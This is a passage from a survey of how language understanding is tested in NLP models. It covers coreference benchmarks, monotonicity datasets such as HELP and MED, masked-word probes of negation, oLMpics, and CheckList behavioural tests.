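Memorisation might also explain a drop, since a model that had seen the original questions in training would lose that advantage on a paraphrase. Gevers and colleagues searched two public collections of training text for complete questions from the validation set. They found none in the Pile, but the largest model trained on it, Pythia 12B, fell from 63% to 52%. They found 22 in RedPajama, all in academic papers. Llama 1 models, which Gevers and colleagues treat as trained on RedPajama, did not do significantly better on these 22 questions than on the rest. A modest advantage could go undetected with so few questions, but 22 could hardly cause a drop of around ten points.

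More than half of the original Winograd schemas appear in the RedPajama training corpus. Llama 2 70B's accuracy on a sample of 100 schemas fell from 88% to 66% when they were paraphrased. The models tested all date from 2024 or earlier, so the drop in current models may be quite different.

### Tests of coreference itself

Other tests measure coreference for its own sake, not as evidence of common sense. *Quoref* (Dasigi, Liu and colleagues, 2019) contains more than 24,000 questions about 4,700 Wikipedia paragraphs. In one paragraph, Hippolyta has a daughter, Diana, who later "defies her mother". The question asks for the name of the person whose daughter defies her, so a model has to connect "her mother" with Hippolyta.

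Workers wrote the questions while a BERT model tried to answer them, and could submit only those it got wrong. Dasigi and colleagues examined 100 questions and found that 78% required resolving coreference, while only 10% required common sense. The other 22% could be answered without resolving coreference. For example, if Bristol is the only city mentioned in a paragraph that says "the city was bombed", a model can answer "Which city was bombed?" by finding the name of a city.

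The best model scored 70.5 on F1, which measures word overlap between its answer and the correct one, while the researchers themselves scored 93.4. Many Wikipedia paragraphs are mostly about one person or thing, and models again used this as a shortcut. When BERT was right, its answer was the first or most frequently mentioned entity 51% of the time, compared with 12% when it was wrong. *Coreference Reasoning in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) showed that models that did well on Quoref did considerably worse on a sample with fewer such biases, and had particular trouble when the two coreferring expressions were far apart. Training them on texts with marked antecedents improved their results.

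Winogender, a set of 720 sentences from 2018, tests for gender bias in how systems resolve pronouns. If a surgeon operates on a child and the text then mentions "her tumor", the tumor is the child's, and changing "her" to "his" should not change the answer. For feminine pronouns, an older rule-based program scored 38.3% when the pronoun matched the occupation's majority gender and 10.0% when it didn't. RoBERTa, after training on WinoGrande, scored 97.5% and 96.7%.

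More recent work suggests that high scores on one coreference test don't guarantee high scores on another. In *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, Porada (2025) found that standard benchmarks define coreference differently and rank the same models in different orders. Language models did better than earlier systems on some kinds of text and some types of coreference, but often failed after small changes to the context that wouldn't confuse a person.

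Tests in other languages face further problems. Translators of the Winograd schemas into Portuguese had to drop eight sentences, partly because grammatical gender can reveal the antecedent. For Chinese, the CLUE benchmark includes 1,838 questions, drawn from 36 contemporary literary works, about whether a given pronoun and noun phrase refer to the same thing. Chinese speakers often leave out a pronoun where English requires one, and questions about written pronouns can't test whether a model works out who or what is meant in those cases.

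## Monotonicity: replacing a word with a broader or narrower one, 2019 onwards

Monotonicity inferences require much less world knowledge than resolving some pronouns does. A reader only needs to know that puppies are dogs to infer "No puppies bark" from "No dogs bark". Yet the best model in the first GLUE results did no better than chance in downward contexts like this one, where a narrower word can replace a broader one, though the set of examples was very small. In 2019 researchers began to build larger suites to find out how general the problem was and whether more training would solve it.

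### The two arguments of a quantifier

Many monotonicity tests use quantifiers such as "every", "some" and "no". A quantifier relates two sets, called its arguments. In "Every dog barks", the first set, *A*, contains the dogs and the second, *B*, contains the things that bark. The sentence is true if *A* is a subset of *B*, written *A* ⊆ *B*.

Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, give the standard definitions. A quantifier *Q* is upward monotone in its second argument if

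*Q*(*A*, *B*) and *B* ⊆ *B*′ imply *Q*(*A*, *B*′)

and downward monotone if

*Q*(*A*, *B*) and *B*′ ⊆ *B* imply *Q*(*A*, *B*′).

"Many Amsterdammers ride a heavy bike to work" entails "Many Amsterdammers ride a bike to work", because everyone who rides a heavy bike rides a bike. If "few" replaces "many", the second sentence entails the first. The definitions for the first argument are the same, except that *A* changes and *B* stays fixed.

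| Quantifier | True when | First argument | Second argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| every | *A* ⊆ *B* | downward | upward |
| some | *A* and *B* share at least one member | upward | upward |
| no | *A* and *B* share no members | downward | downward |
| most | more than half of *A* is in *B* | neither | upward |
| exactly three | *A* and *B* share three members | neither | neither |

A true sentence with "every" stays true when its first argument becomes narrower or its second becomes broader, so "Every dog barks" entails both "Every puppy barks" and "Every dog makes a noise". "Most dogs bark" entails neither "Most puppies bark", since puppies may be too young to bark, nor "Most animals bark".

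In 1981 the linguists Jon Barwise and Robin Cooper proposed that every simple quantifier in any language is either monotone or equivalent to monotone ones joined by "and". "Exactly three" qualifies because it means "at least three and at most three". "An even number of" does not, so if they are right, no language has a simple word for it.

### Nested contexts and natural logic

Many other expressions create downward contexts, including "not", "without", "rarely", "deny", "lack of" and "if". A downward context inside another becomes upward. "All" makes "new workers" downward in "All new workers joined for a dinner", but adding "not" reverses this, so "Not all new workers joined for a dinner" entails "Not all workers joined for a dinner".

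The rule works like multiplying signs. Give each upward context +1, each downward context −1 and each context that is neither 0, then multiply the values of all the contexts that contain the term. Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019), in *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?*, discuss the sentence "When every young person bought a ticket, that shop was open". Its directions can be worked out as follows:

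1. "When" makes the clause that it introduces downward (−1).
2. Inside that clause, "every" makes "young person" downward (−1) and "bought a ticket" upward (+1).
3. For "young person", −1 × −1 = +1, so a broader term is safe.
4. For "bought a ticket", −1 × +1 = −1, so a narrower term is safe.

The sentence therefore entails "When every person bought a movie ticket, that shop was open". The inference is correct because whenever every person has bought a movie ticket, every young person has too.

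These rules are the core of natural logic, the method used in the first program with reported results on FraCaS. In *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models* (2021), Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues treat a context as a sentence with a gap, such as "I ate some ___ for breakfast". The answer then depends only on which of the two terms is broader and whether the gap is upward or downward.

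A program that applies the rules directly has to find the operators in a sentence and determine which words each one affects. This takes an accurate parser and rules written by experts. A neural network has to learn the equivalent from examples, and the usual training data contained very few. Yanaka and colleagues found 77 downward inferences in the training portion of MultiNLI, a dataset of about 392,000 sentence pairs from many kinds of text.

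### HELP and MED

The same researchers built two datasets in 2019: HELP for training models and MED, the Monotonicity Entailment Dataset, for testing them.

*HELP* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2019) contains sentence pairs generated automatically from a collection of sentences with detailed grammatical annotations. The program found an operator such as "every" or "not" and worked out the direction of each argument. It then replaced a word with a broader or narrower one from WordNet, a database of word meanings, or deleted a modifier. For example, it changed "Tom bought some Mexican sunflowers for Mary" to "Tom bought some flowers for Mary". It labelled each pair by rule, here as entailment, and swapping the two sentences produced a neutral pair.

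HELP has about 36,000 pairs, of which 21,192 are downward and 7,784 upward. Automatic replacement often produced strange English, such as "You have no driving happening", where "happening" replaced "experience". The researchers judged 146 of 500 sampled pairs unnatural but kept such pairs because they intended HELP only for training.

Paid online workers did the rewriting for MED, to make its sentences more natural. Each worker saw a sentence with one part underlined and wrote three more specific replacements for that part. The workers did not need to know any logic. Every replacement narrowed the term, so the label was entailment in a downward context and non-entailment in an upward one.

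This produced 15,339 pairs. Three workers then judged each pair, and the researchers kept only the 3,354 (22%) for which all three chose the label that the rules predicted. Disputed labels are therefore unlikely to explain a model's errors on these pairs. The low proportion doesn't mean that people reason badly about the rest, since workers could also reject a pair as unnatural.

The researchers swapped premise and hypothesis in some pairs to balance the labels, which brought the total to 4,068. They added 1,184 examples from linguistics publications, 93 from the GLUE diagnostic set and 37 from FraCaS. MED thus has 5,382 pairs: 1,820 upward, 3,270 downward and 292 that are neither. (Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, counts two more downward pairs and two fewer upward ones in the released file.)

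The table shows the percentage of MED pairs that some of the models got right. BiMPM and ESIM compare the two sentences using recurrent networks, and KIM also uses a database of word relations. The last row shows BERT's score after the researchers added HELP to its training data.

| Model | Training data | Upward | Downward | Neither | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiMPM | SNLI | 53.5 | 57.6 | 27.4 | 54.6 |
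| ESIM | SNLI | 71.1 | 45.2 | 41.8 | 53.8 |
| KIM | SNLI | 78.8 | 30.3 | 53.1 | 48.0 |
| BERT | MultiNLI | 82.7 | 22.8 | 52.7 | 44.7 |
| BERT | MultiNLI and HELP | 76.0 | 70.3 | 59.9 | 71.6 |

Without HELP, no model reached 55%, and always answering "entailment" would have scored 50.4%. BERT's 22.8% on downward pairs is far below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. It had evidently learned a rule that works in upward contexts and applied it in downward ones too. KIM's extra knowledge of word meanings didn't help it in downward contexts either, which suggests that the models' main problem was direction, not vocabulary.

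People also find some downward inferences difficult, but operators such as "no" and "most" seem to account for little of the disagreement in ordinary NLI data. Choi analysed 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI, each labelled by 100 people. Annotators disagreed slightly more about hypotheses with a downward or non-monotone operator, although errors in the automatic tagging could explain this. Logical features explained only a few percent of the variation between pairs. The collection contains only pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the figure may differ for NLI data in general.

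### Changing the training mix

Training on HELP raised BERT's score on downward pairs by 47.5 points and lowered its score on upward pairs by 6.7. Yanaka and colleagues then trained BERT on HELP examples of only one direction. Adding upward examples improved BERT on upward pairs and worsened it on downward ones, and adding downward examples had the opposite effect. They also fixed the total at 5,000 examples and varied the proportion of each direction. Once more than half were downward, BERT did better on downward pairs than on upward ones.

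A model that had learned what "every" and "not" do could improve in one direction without getting worse in the other. The researchers concluded that BERT's accuracy depended on which direction was more common in its training data.

MED includes 240 pairs in which one downward context lies inside another, so the replaced term ends up in an upward context. BERT got 74.2% of these right before training on HELP and 28.7% afterwards. Its earlier score was probably high because it treated every context as upward. After HELP, it seems to have reversed the inference whenever it found a downward operator, without accounting for a second operator that reversed it again.

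"Few" supports downward inferences, while "a few" supports upward ones. "Few of the books had typical readers" means that not many did, while "A few of the books had typical readers" means that some did. Of the 394 MED pairs that all the models got wrong, 148 were downward inferences with "few". When the researchers replaced "few" with "a few", BERT gave the same answers.

### Whether a little training is enough

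A model may fail on downward inferences because its network can't learn the pattern or because its training data contained few examples of it. Researchers try to tell which by "inoculation", which means fine-tuning the trained model on some examples of the type it fails on and testing it again. If the model now passes and keeps its score on the original dataset, the training data probably caused the failure.

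In 2020, Atticus Geiger and colleagues created MoNLI, a set of sentence pairs for testing how negation affects the replacement of a word with a broader or narrower one. Models trained on ordinary NLI data gave the opposite of the correct answer in downward contexts. According to Rozanova and colleagues, extra training improved performance on MoNLI with little loss on SNLI. Geiger's team also found evidence that the network internally represented which of the two words was broader and used this to determine its answer.

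Kyle Richardson and colleagues tried inoculation with semantic fragments, also in 2020. A semantic fragment is a small, rule-governed part of English from which a program can generate any number of labelled examples. They used separate fragments for negation, quantifiers, conditionals, comparatives and monotonicity, among others. The extra training also had some success.

These results show that a lack of examples caused at least part of the failure. They are weaker evidence of a general ability, because test examples from the same source as the training examples tend to follow the same patterns. Training on HELP and testing on MED is harder, since the two sets share only 15% of their vocabulary. BERT improved from 40.9% to 74.3% on the crowd-written part of MED, but only from 56.6% to 63.3% on the examples from linguistics publications and earlier suites. On the upward examples in that second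 group, it fell from 74.5% to 60.8%.

Yanaka and colleagues found a similar pattern on the GLUE diagnostic set, which has 30 downward examples. Training with HELP raised BERT's correlation with the correct labels (multiplied by 100) from −67.5 to 29.8, and lowered its accuracy on MultiNLI by only 0.2 percentage points. Training with 500,000 artificial sentence pairs, such as "Every dwarf licks no rifle" and "No ugly dwarf licks some rifle", raised the correlation only to −49.3. HELP was less than a tenth of that size, so the type of example mattered more than the number.

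However, HELP barely improved results on "or". The three models tested all failed on the same 68 problems from GLUE and FraCaS, with or without HELP. In 44 of them, every word of the hypothesis was already in the premise but the inference was invalid, as in "He is either in London or in Paris" and "He is in London". In another 13, the inference was valid even though the hypothesis contained extra words. HELP has about 21,000 problems of these types, so a lack of examples probably wasn't the cause. The models may have treated deleted words as a sign of entailment, a shortcut that Wang and colleagues had noticed.

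Rozanova and colleagues adapted HELP into a task in which a model classifies a context as upward or downward, and added this task to the model's NLI training. They report that this can greatly improve performance in downward contexts.

Programs that applied the rules directly did better on MED than any of these networks. NeuralLog (2021) marks the direction of each word in the premise, then searches for a series of permitted replacements that leads to the hypothesis. It uses language models only to compare sentences and recognise paraphrases, and it got about 93% of MED right.

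### "Any" and "ever"

Some English words, called negative polarity items, are acceptable mainly in downward contexts. Examples are "any", "anyone", "ever" and "yet". "Mary didn't eat any cookies" is normal, but "Mary ate any cookies" is not. The more readily people accept a downward inference in a context, the more acceptable they tend to find "any" there. A language model might therefore learn something about monotonicity from where these words occur in ordinary text, without NLI training.

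*Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing* (Jumelet, Denić and colleagues, 2021) tested this with small recurrent networks trained on about 90 million words of Wikipedia. It compared, for example, the probability of "ever" after "A lady rarely" with its probability after "A lady sometimes". Across nine types of context, the networks gave the NPI a higher probability in the downward context in 72% to 93% of cases.

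A network could do this by memorising phrases such as "rarely ever". To test this, the researchers removed every sentence in which a negative polarity item followed one type of operator and trained new networks on the rest. For adverbs, the training data still included sentences like "Mary rarely ate cookies" but not "Mary rarely ate any cookies". Accuracy fell from 88% to 81% for adverbs such as "rarely" and from 80% to 65% for conditionals. It stayed above 50% for all nine types, so memorised phrases explain only part of the original result.

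A simple classifier was 97% accurate at identifying downward contexts from a network's internal activity. Its accuracy was 95% for networks trained on text with no negative polarity items, so these networks had learned to distinguish the contexts without words like "any".

But a model can recognise a downward context without drawing the right inferences from it. As Jumelet and colleagues acknowledge, the networks may have detected some other property that these contexts share. Even a model that represents whether a context is upward or downward might not use that information in an NLI test if its fine-tuning data almost never required it. BERT's results on MED are consistent with this explanation, although BERT is a different kind of network.

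### Prompted models

The leading models of 2026 appear to have no published results on MED or a comparable suite. The 2019 scores come from models fine-tuned on NLI data with almost no downward examples, so they are weak evidence of how current systems would perform.

Early prompted models also did poorly. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored close to 50% on a two-way test that combined MED with semantic fragments, even with worked examples in the prompt. GPT-4 did better on samples from MED, but *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2023) found that one version did better when the correct answer was entailment and another did better when it was not.

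*In the Mood for Inference* (Noble, Blanck and Wijnholds, 2025), a paper at the 2025 workshop on Natural Logic Meets Machine Learning (NALOMA), tested Zephyr 7B, a small open model, on examples from MED and the semantic fragments. The model got 58.3% of the entailments and 34.8% of the non-entailments right, an average of about 47%. When it translated the sentences into logical formulas before answering, the figures were 46.8% and 47.8%, so it predicted entailment less often but was hardly more accurate.

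They also gave the formulas to a theorem prover, a program that searches for formal proofs. It got 90.9% of the non-entailments right but only 16.7% of the entailments. The first figure is inflated because the researchers counted every failure to find a proof as "non-entailment". They chose Zephyr partly because its training data is public, but its results are a poor guide to what much larger models can do.

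Newer models do very well on syllogisms, a related task. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested whether 14 models could tell if the conclusions of 160 syllogisms followed logically. Six scored above 95%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 99.6%. Some syllogisms are monotonicity inferences with the relation between the terms spelled out. From "All dogs are animals" and "No animals are plants", it follows that no dogs are plants, because "dogs" is narrower than "animals" and "no" creates a downward context. Models that can do this reliably would probably do much better on MED than BERT did, although MED leaves the relation between the terms for the model to supply.

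Rewording a logic problem can still cause errors. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) measured whether models answered consistently across versions of 350 problems. Without extended reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 98.9% of the original problems right and was consistent on 91.7% of the versions with a reworded quantifier. With extended reasoning, these figures fell to 92.9% and 78.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most consistent on reworded quantifiers, at 93.3%. The results suggest that quantifiers still caused some difficulty for models that solved nearly all the original problems, though the rewordings don't test whether a model can replace a term with a broader or narrower one.

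## Masked word tests of negation and multistep reasoning, 2019 to 2020

The BERT models that failed in downward contexts had all been fine-tuned on NLI data, which may have caused the failure. In 2019 researchers began using masked word tests to find out what BERT had learned from pretraining alone.

To ask about the sizes of animals, a tester might give BERT "A cat is ___ than a mouse", with a special marker in the gap. BERT gives a score to each of the roughly 30,000 words and word pieces in its vocabulary. The tester can look at the highest-scoring words or compare only a few candidates, such as "larger" and "smaller". If *s*(*w*) is the score of candidate *w*, its probability is

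*P*(*w*) = exp(*s*(*w*)) / Σ exp(*s*(*v*))

where the sum runs over all the candidates *v*. The most probable candidate counts as the model's answer. "Larger" is therefore right even if BERT gave "faster" a higher score than either candidate.

### Tests from brain experiments

*What BERT Is Not* (Ettinger, 2020) adapted sentences from experiments on human readers. Psychologists can measure which words readers expect by asking them to complete a sentence in their own time. They can also record the N400, an electrical brain response about 400 milliseconds after a word appears, which reflects how well the word fits. Ettinger chose sentences for which the two measures disagree, because the N400 does not reflect some of the information that people use when they have time to think.

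The negation sentences come from a 1983 study by Ira Fischler and colleagues. After "A robin is a", readers' brain responses showed that they expected "bird" more than "tree". The same was true after "A robin is not a", as if the readers had not yet taken "not" into account.

Ettinger built 72 items from 18 nouns such as "robin". Each noun appears in a sentence with "not" and one without it, and each sentence has a true and a false ending. These items and some additional sentences make up a set called NEG-88 in Ettinger's 2019 preprint and NEG-136 in the published paper, which counts the additional sentences differently.

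The set has two measures, accuracy and sensitivity. Accuracy is the share of sentences for which the expected word is among the model's top predictions. Ettinger measured accuracy only on sentences without "not", because thousands of words could truthfully complete "A robin is not a ___". Sensitivity is the share of sentences for which the model gives the true ending a higher probability than the false one.

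The larger of the two BERT models had the right category among its top five words for every affirmative sentence. It ranked the category first in only 44.4% of them, and in the rest its first choice repeated the subject, as in "A daisy is a daisy". Both models preferred the true ending in every affirmative sentence and in no negative ones. They preferred "bird" to "tree" with or without "not", so they never got both sentences of a pair right.

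BERT was more sensitive to reversals of who did what to whom, which another of Ettinger's sets tested. For example, a restaurant owner forgot "which customer the waitress had ___" or "which waitress the customer had ___". The larger model gave a verb such as "served" a higher probability in the appropriate version 86.4% of the time, though often by a small margin.

As a check, Ettinger added sentences from a 2008 study that compared things people might naturally say with things they probably wouldn't. A natural example is "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___" (easy or difficult), and a less natural one is "Vitamins and proteins aren't very ___" (good or bad). The larger BERT model preferred the true ending in all the natural negative sentences and in none of the less natural ones, but there were only eight sentences of each type. Ettinger suspects that BERT did well on the natural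 ones because similar statements are common in its training text. Its top five words for describing how smokers find quitting included both "difficult" and "easy".

### Negated facts

A much larger test used LAMA, a collection of factual statements, each with a missing word. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, inserted "not" or a similar word to make 42,867 negated statements. BERT's top prediction was "fly" for both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___".

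"Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models" (2020) concluded that pretrained models do not distinguish statements from their negations, such as "Birds can [MASK]" and "Birds cannot [MASK]". That conclusion is too strong for BERT. The larger BERT model kept the same top answer after negation for between 0.3% and 54.2% of statements, depending on the source of the facts. One version of ELMo, an older model, kept it for up to 89.4%. But when BERT's top answer changed, the new answer was not necessarily true, and the rest of its ranking usually changed little.

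Kassner and Schütze suspected that models had seen too few negative sentences, so they trained a new BERT model on an artificial language with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, such as "*x* is good" and "*x* is not bad". The language had 200 subjects and ten pairs of opposite adjectives. For 30% of the subjects, the training text included only the positive sentences or only the negative ones, and the model had to supply the others. The model got about 90% of the sentences from its training text right but only about 20% of the new ones. When they fine-tuned it to label sentences as true or false, it got 100% of new sentences right.

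The network could therefore learn what "not" does, but it hadn't learned this from predicting hidden words. A shortage of negative sentences can't fully explain the failure, since this training text had plenty.

### True sentences that nobody says

A low probability for "tree" in "A robin is not a [MASK]" doesn't prove that BERT mishandles "not". BERT is trained to predict what people write, whether or not it is true, and people rarely write "A robin is not a tree" because they usually deny things that someone might believe. Kassner and Schütze also point out that a model can't leave the gap empty when it has no good answer.

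Later researchers tried to make the test fairer. *Compositional and Lexical Semantics in RoBERTa, BERT and DistilBERT* (2020) proposes a context in which "Robin" could be the name of anything, even a tree, so that a model couldn't rely on facts about robins. Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022), in *Context Matters*, tested negation as people use it in conversation, with a context sentence before the one containing the gap, and reported much better results. But *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (2023) repeated their experiment with added controls. The larger BERT model passed the basic test but failed the controls, so its earlier success may not have depended on understanding "not".

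The small number of sentences is another weakness. Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023), in *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, expanded Ettinger's 18 simple pairs to 770 using templates and, separately, to 750 using GPT-3. The larger BERT model's top-five accuracy on affirmative sentences fell from 100% to 65.1% on the template set and 53.8% on the GPT-3 set. When people filled in one word to complete a sample of the new sentences, they gave the expected word 58.5% of the time on the template set and 45.5% on the GPT-3 set, so many of the answers counted as wrong were probably reasonable.

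Shivagunde and colleagues also found BERT more sensitive to negation than it had appeared on the original set. Adding "not" changed the larger model's top word in 33.3% of pairs on the original set, but in 53.5% and 40.3% on the two new sets. This measure includes any change, even from one false ending to another, so it doesn't contradict Ettinger's finding that BERT always preferred the false ending.

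### The eight oLMpics tasks

In *oLMpics*, Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019) extended the method from negation to reasoning. They wanted to separate the abilities a model acquires in pretraining from those it learns only through fine-tuning for a test.

The table gives percentages for RoBERTa-large, the most successful of the five models tested. The baseline is a simple network that starts with fixed word representations and learns the task from the same examples. Two of the researchers provided the human scores.

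| Task | Example (correct answer) | Chance | People | Before fine-tuning | Best after fine-tuning | Baseline after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-Never | A chicken ___ has horns (never) | 20 | 91 | 14 | 55 | 56 |
| Age Comparison | A 21 year old person is ___ than me in age, if I am a 35 year old person (younger) | 50 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 79 |
| Objects Comparison | The size of an airplane is ___ than the size of a house (larger) | 50 | 100 | 84 | 91 | 74 |
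| Antonym Negation | It was ___ hot, it was really cold (not) | 50 | 90 | 75 | 91 | 80 |
| Property Conjunction | What is usually located at hand and used for writing? (pen) | 33 | 92 | – | 87 | 49 |
| Taxonomy Conjunction | A ferry and a floatplane are both a type of ___ (vehicle) | 33 | 85 | 45 | 56 | 47 |
| Encyclopedic Composition | When did the band where Junior Cony played first form? (1978) | 33 | 85 | – | 50 | 54 |
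| Multi-Hop Composition | When comparing a 23, a 38 and a 31 year old, the ___ is oldest (second) | 33 | 100 | 29 | 49 | 48 |

Two tasks have no score before fine-tuning because their answers are often longer than one word. The model needs an extra output layer to choose among them, and that layer is useless until it has been trained.

A high score before fine-tuning is good evidence of something learned in pretraining, but a low score may only mean that the wording was unfamiliar. Talmor and colleagues tried several wordings and kept the one on which models did best. Because even that wording might have been unfamiliar, they also fine-tuned each model on increasing numbers of examples, usually from 62 to about 4,000. A model that already has an ability should need only a few examples to get used to the wording. In the masked word tasks, they trained only the small network that turns BERT's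 or RoBERTa's internal representation into a word.

They then repeated the training with most of the language removed. An age comparison became "24 ___ 55", and the meaningless answers "blah" and "ya" replaced "older" and "younger". RoBERTa-large's accuracy fell from almost 100% to chance, so it had been using the words of the sentence. In a milder version, they replaced only key words, such as "than" and "age", with nonsense.

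On Always-Never, fine-tuning raised RoBERTa-large from 14% to 55%, but the baseline reached 56%, and removing the language made little difference. These controls indicate that the model had mostly learned the task from the fine-tuning examples.

The results on Antonym Negation were more favourable than those on Ettinger's robin sentences. RoBERTa-large chose correctly between "not" and "really" 75% of the time without fine-tuning, while BERT-large was at chance. The two models have the same architecture, but RoBERTa's developers trained it on about ten times as much text.

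Talmor and colleagues report that every model failed half of the eight tasks. In their summary table, no model gets credit for Always-Never, Encyclopedic Composition or Multi-Hop Composition. It isn't clear which task they count as the fourth.

For Encyclopedic Composition, the researchers first taught the models every fact they would need, such as which company Bill Gates founded. Still, no model beat the baseline's 54% on questions that combined two facts, so a lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the failure.

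### Age comparison outside human ages

RoBERTa-large scored 98% on Age Comparison, but Talmor and colleagues found that it compared numbers well only when they were typical human ages, from about 15 to 105.

They also tried sentences about birth years, in which the larger number belongs to the younger person. With years such as 1980 and 2000, the model was right 76% of the time. When they put numbers such as 25 and 40 into the same sentence, it was right only 12% of the time, far below chance. It usually chose the opposite answer, apparently treating the numbers as ages despite the word "born". When they put years into the sentence about ages, it always answered "older".

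RoBERTa's ability to compare numbers was tied to the ages and years that are common in text, whereas a general ability would work for any numbers. A test limited to those common values couldn't have revealed the difference.

### Multi-Hop Composition

Multi-Hop Composition uses the same ages but requires more steps. To fill the gap in "When comparing a 23, a 38 and a 31 year old, the ___ is oldest", a model must:

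1. Identify the three ages and keep track of their order.
2. Work out from "oldest" that it needs the largest number.
3. Compare the ages and find that 38 is the largest.
4. Recognise that "the ___" stands for a person in the list, although the noun is missing.
5. Convert the position of 38 into the word "second".

Before fine-tuning, all five models scored between 29% and 33%, no better than chance. "First", "second" and "third" were all among RoBERTa-large's top ten predictions, so it was producing the right kind of word. After fine-tuning, RoBERTa-large reached 49%, about the same as the baseline. The best result was 65%, from a version of BERT trained to predict whole hidden words instead of pieces of words.

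The format makes this task harder. A person can note that 38 is the largest number and then count along the list, but BERT has to complete every step in one pass through its layers and answer in a single position. Its failure shows that it couldn't combine the steps under those conditions, but doesn't establish that it is unable to reason in several steps.

### Twenty-nine models in 2022

Lialin, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Life after BERT*, ran the oLMpics tasks on 29 models from eight families, with up to 2.8 billion parameters. For GPT-2, which processes text only from left to right, they compared the probabilities of whole sentences. The best score on Multi-Hop Composition without fine-tuning was 37.8%, compared with 34.0% for always giving the most common answer. Larger models were not reliably better.

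After fine-tuning, three models, including RoBERTa-large, scored 100% on the same task, showing that the architecture could represent the solution. Talmor and colleagues had got only 49% from RoBERTa-large, probably because they left most of the network unchanged. Scores on Encyclopedic Composition stayed below 58%, so learning to find the oldest person in a list did not give the models a general ability to combine information.

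On Ettinger's simple negative sentences, most of the newer models scored above zero. RoBERTa-large gave the true ending a higher probability in 33.3% of these sentences and in 66.7% of the affirmative ones. These scores alone don't show that it was sensitive to negation, because the two scores also add up to 100% for any model whose predictions are unaffected by "not". Better evidence is that "not" changed RoBERTa's predictions in 33% of cases.

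Removing the full stop after the gap cut BERT's top-five accuracy on Ettinger's test of everyday inferences from 52.9% to 3%. Without the full stop, BERT may have predicted words that would let the sentence continue.

Lialin and colleagues concluded that existing pretraining methods could not teach a model to combine steps in this way. Later results from much larger models contradict that conclusion.

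### Generative models without written steps

Current chatbots can write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, which removes the main difficulty of Multi-Hop Composition. To measure how much a model can work out internally, researchers now have to stop it from writing them.

In *Beyond Chains of Thought*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2025) tested the reasoning of 18 models by having them show their answers through their choice of language. One item tells the model to respond in a language such as German if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5, and in English if it is smaller, and then gives it an unrelated task. The model has to finish the comparison before writing its first word. The 4,000 items cover eight kinds of reasoning, including reasoning about arithmetic, cause and effect, and other people's beliefs. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored highest, at about 75%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 21.7%.

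The correct language was never English, so a model that always replied in the language of the prompt would score zero. In a control experiment with English as the correct choice, the models averaged 86.5%. Hagendorff and Fabi take this as evidence that the models were not relying on superficial cues, though they acknowledge that they can't rule out shortcuts. The control is weak because a model that tended to reply in English would also score high.

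Other tests use questions that require two facts in succession, such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" together so often that it can guess the answer without working out the year. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2025) therefore excludes questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

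*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoids the problem by fine-tuning models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without written steps, the models could not combine two invented facts even though they knew both, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar failure when the training examples did not cover the second step. A looped network, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly, avoided this failure.

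The largest models have improved at multistep reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026) tests models on questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died, and requires an immediate answer. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step questions right, compared with 31% and 7% for Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.

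Smaller models still fail at a task much like Multi-Hop Composition. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives a model the birth years of three people, specifies which of them shares a birth year with each member of a second group of three, and asks when someone in the second group was born. None of the models tested, which had up to 8 billion parameters and were trained on up to 1 trillion tokens of text, reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. Changing the wording or the answer format didn't help. Gemini 3 Pro's better results may come from its greater scale, but it was also tested on facts learned in training, while the birth years were given in the prompt.

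## CheckList and generated tests, 2020 onwards

Masked word tests measure what a model has learned from predicting words. A company that buys a program to sort customer reviews cares more about whether the finished program can handle a word like "not". In 2020, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced CheckList, a method for writing behavioural tests of such programs. Their paper won the best overall paper award at that year's ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference.

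### Capabilities and test types

The method comes from software engineering. The tester draws up a table with a row for each ability the program needs, which Ribeiro and colleagues call a capability, and a column for each type of test. They suggest at least ten capabilities: vocabulary, taxonomy (synonyms, antonyms and categories), robustness to typing errors, named entities, fairness, the order of events, negation, coreference, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logic. The tester then tries to write at least one test for each cell, although some combinations make no sense.

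There are three types of test:

- A Minimum Functionality Test is a set of simple examples with known answers. It resembles a unit test, with which programmers check one small piece of code. For instance, a sentiment program should label "This was a good flight" as positive.
- An Invariance Test changes an example in a way that should not affect the answer. Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline should leave its sentiment the same.
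- A Directional Expectation Test makes a change that should affect the answer in a known way. If the tester adds "You are lame." to the end of the tweet, the predicted sentiment should not become more positive.

Invariance and directional tests compare a program's answers before and after a change to the text, so the tester can use ordinary text without knowing the right answers. To ignore small fluctuations, Ribeiro and colleagues counted a failure only if the program's score moved by more than 0.1. Google's commercial sentiment program still failed 20.8% of the tests that changed a location and 34.6% of those that added a negative phrase.

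### Building a test from a template

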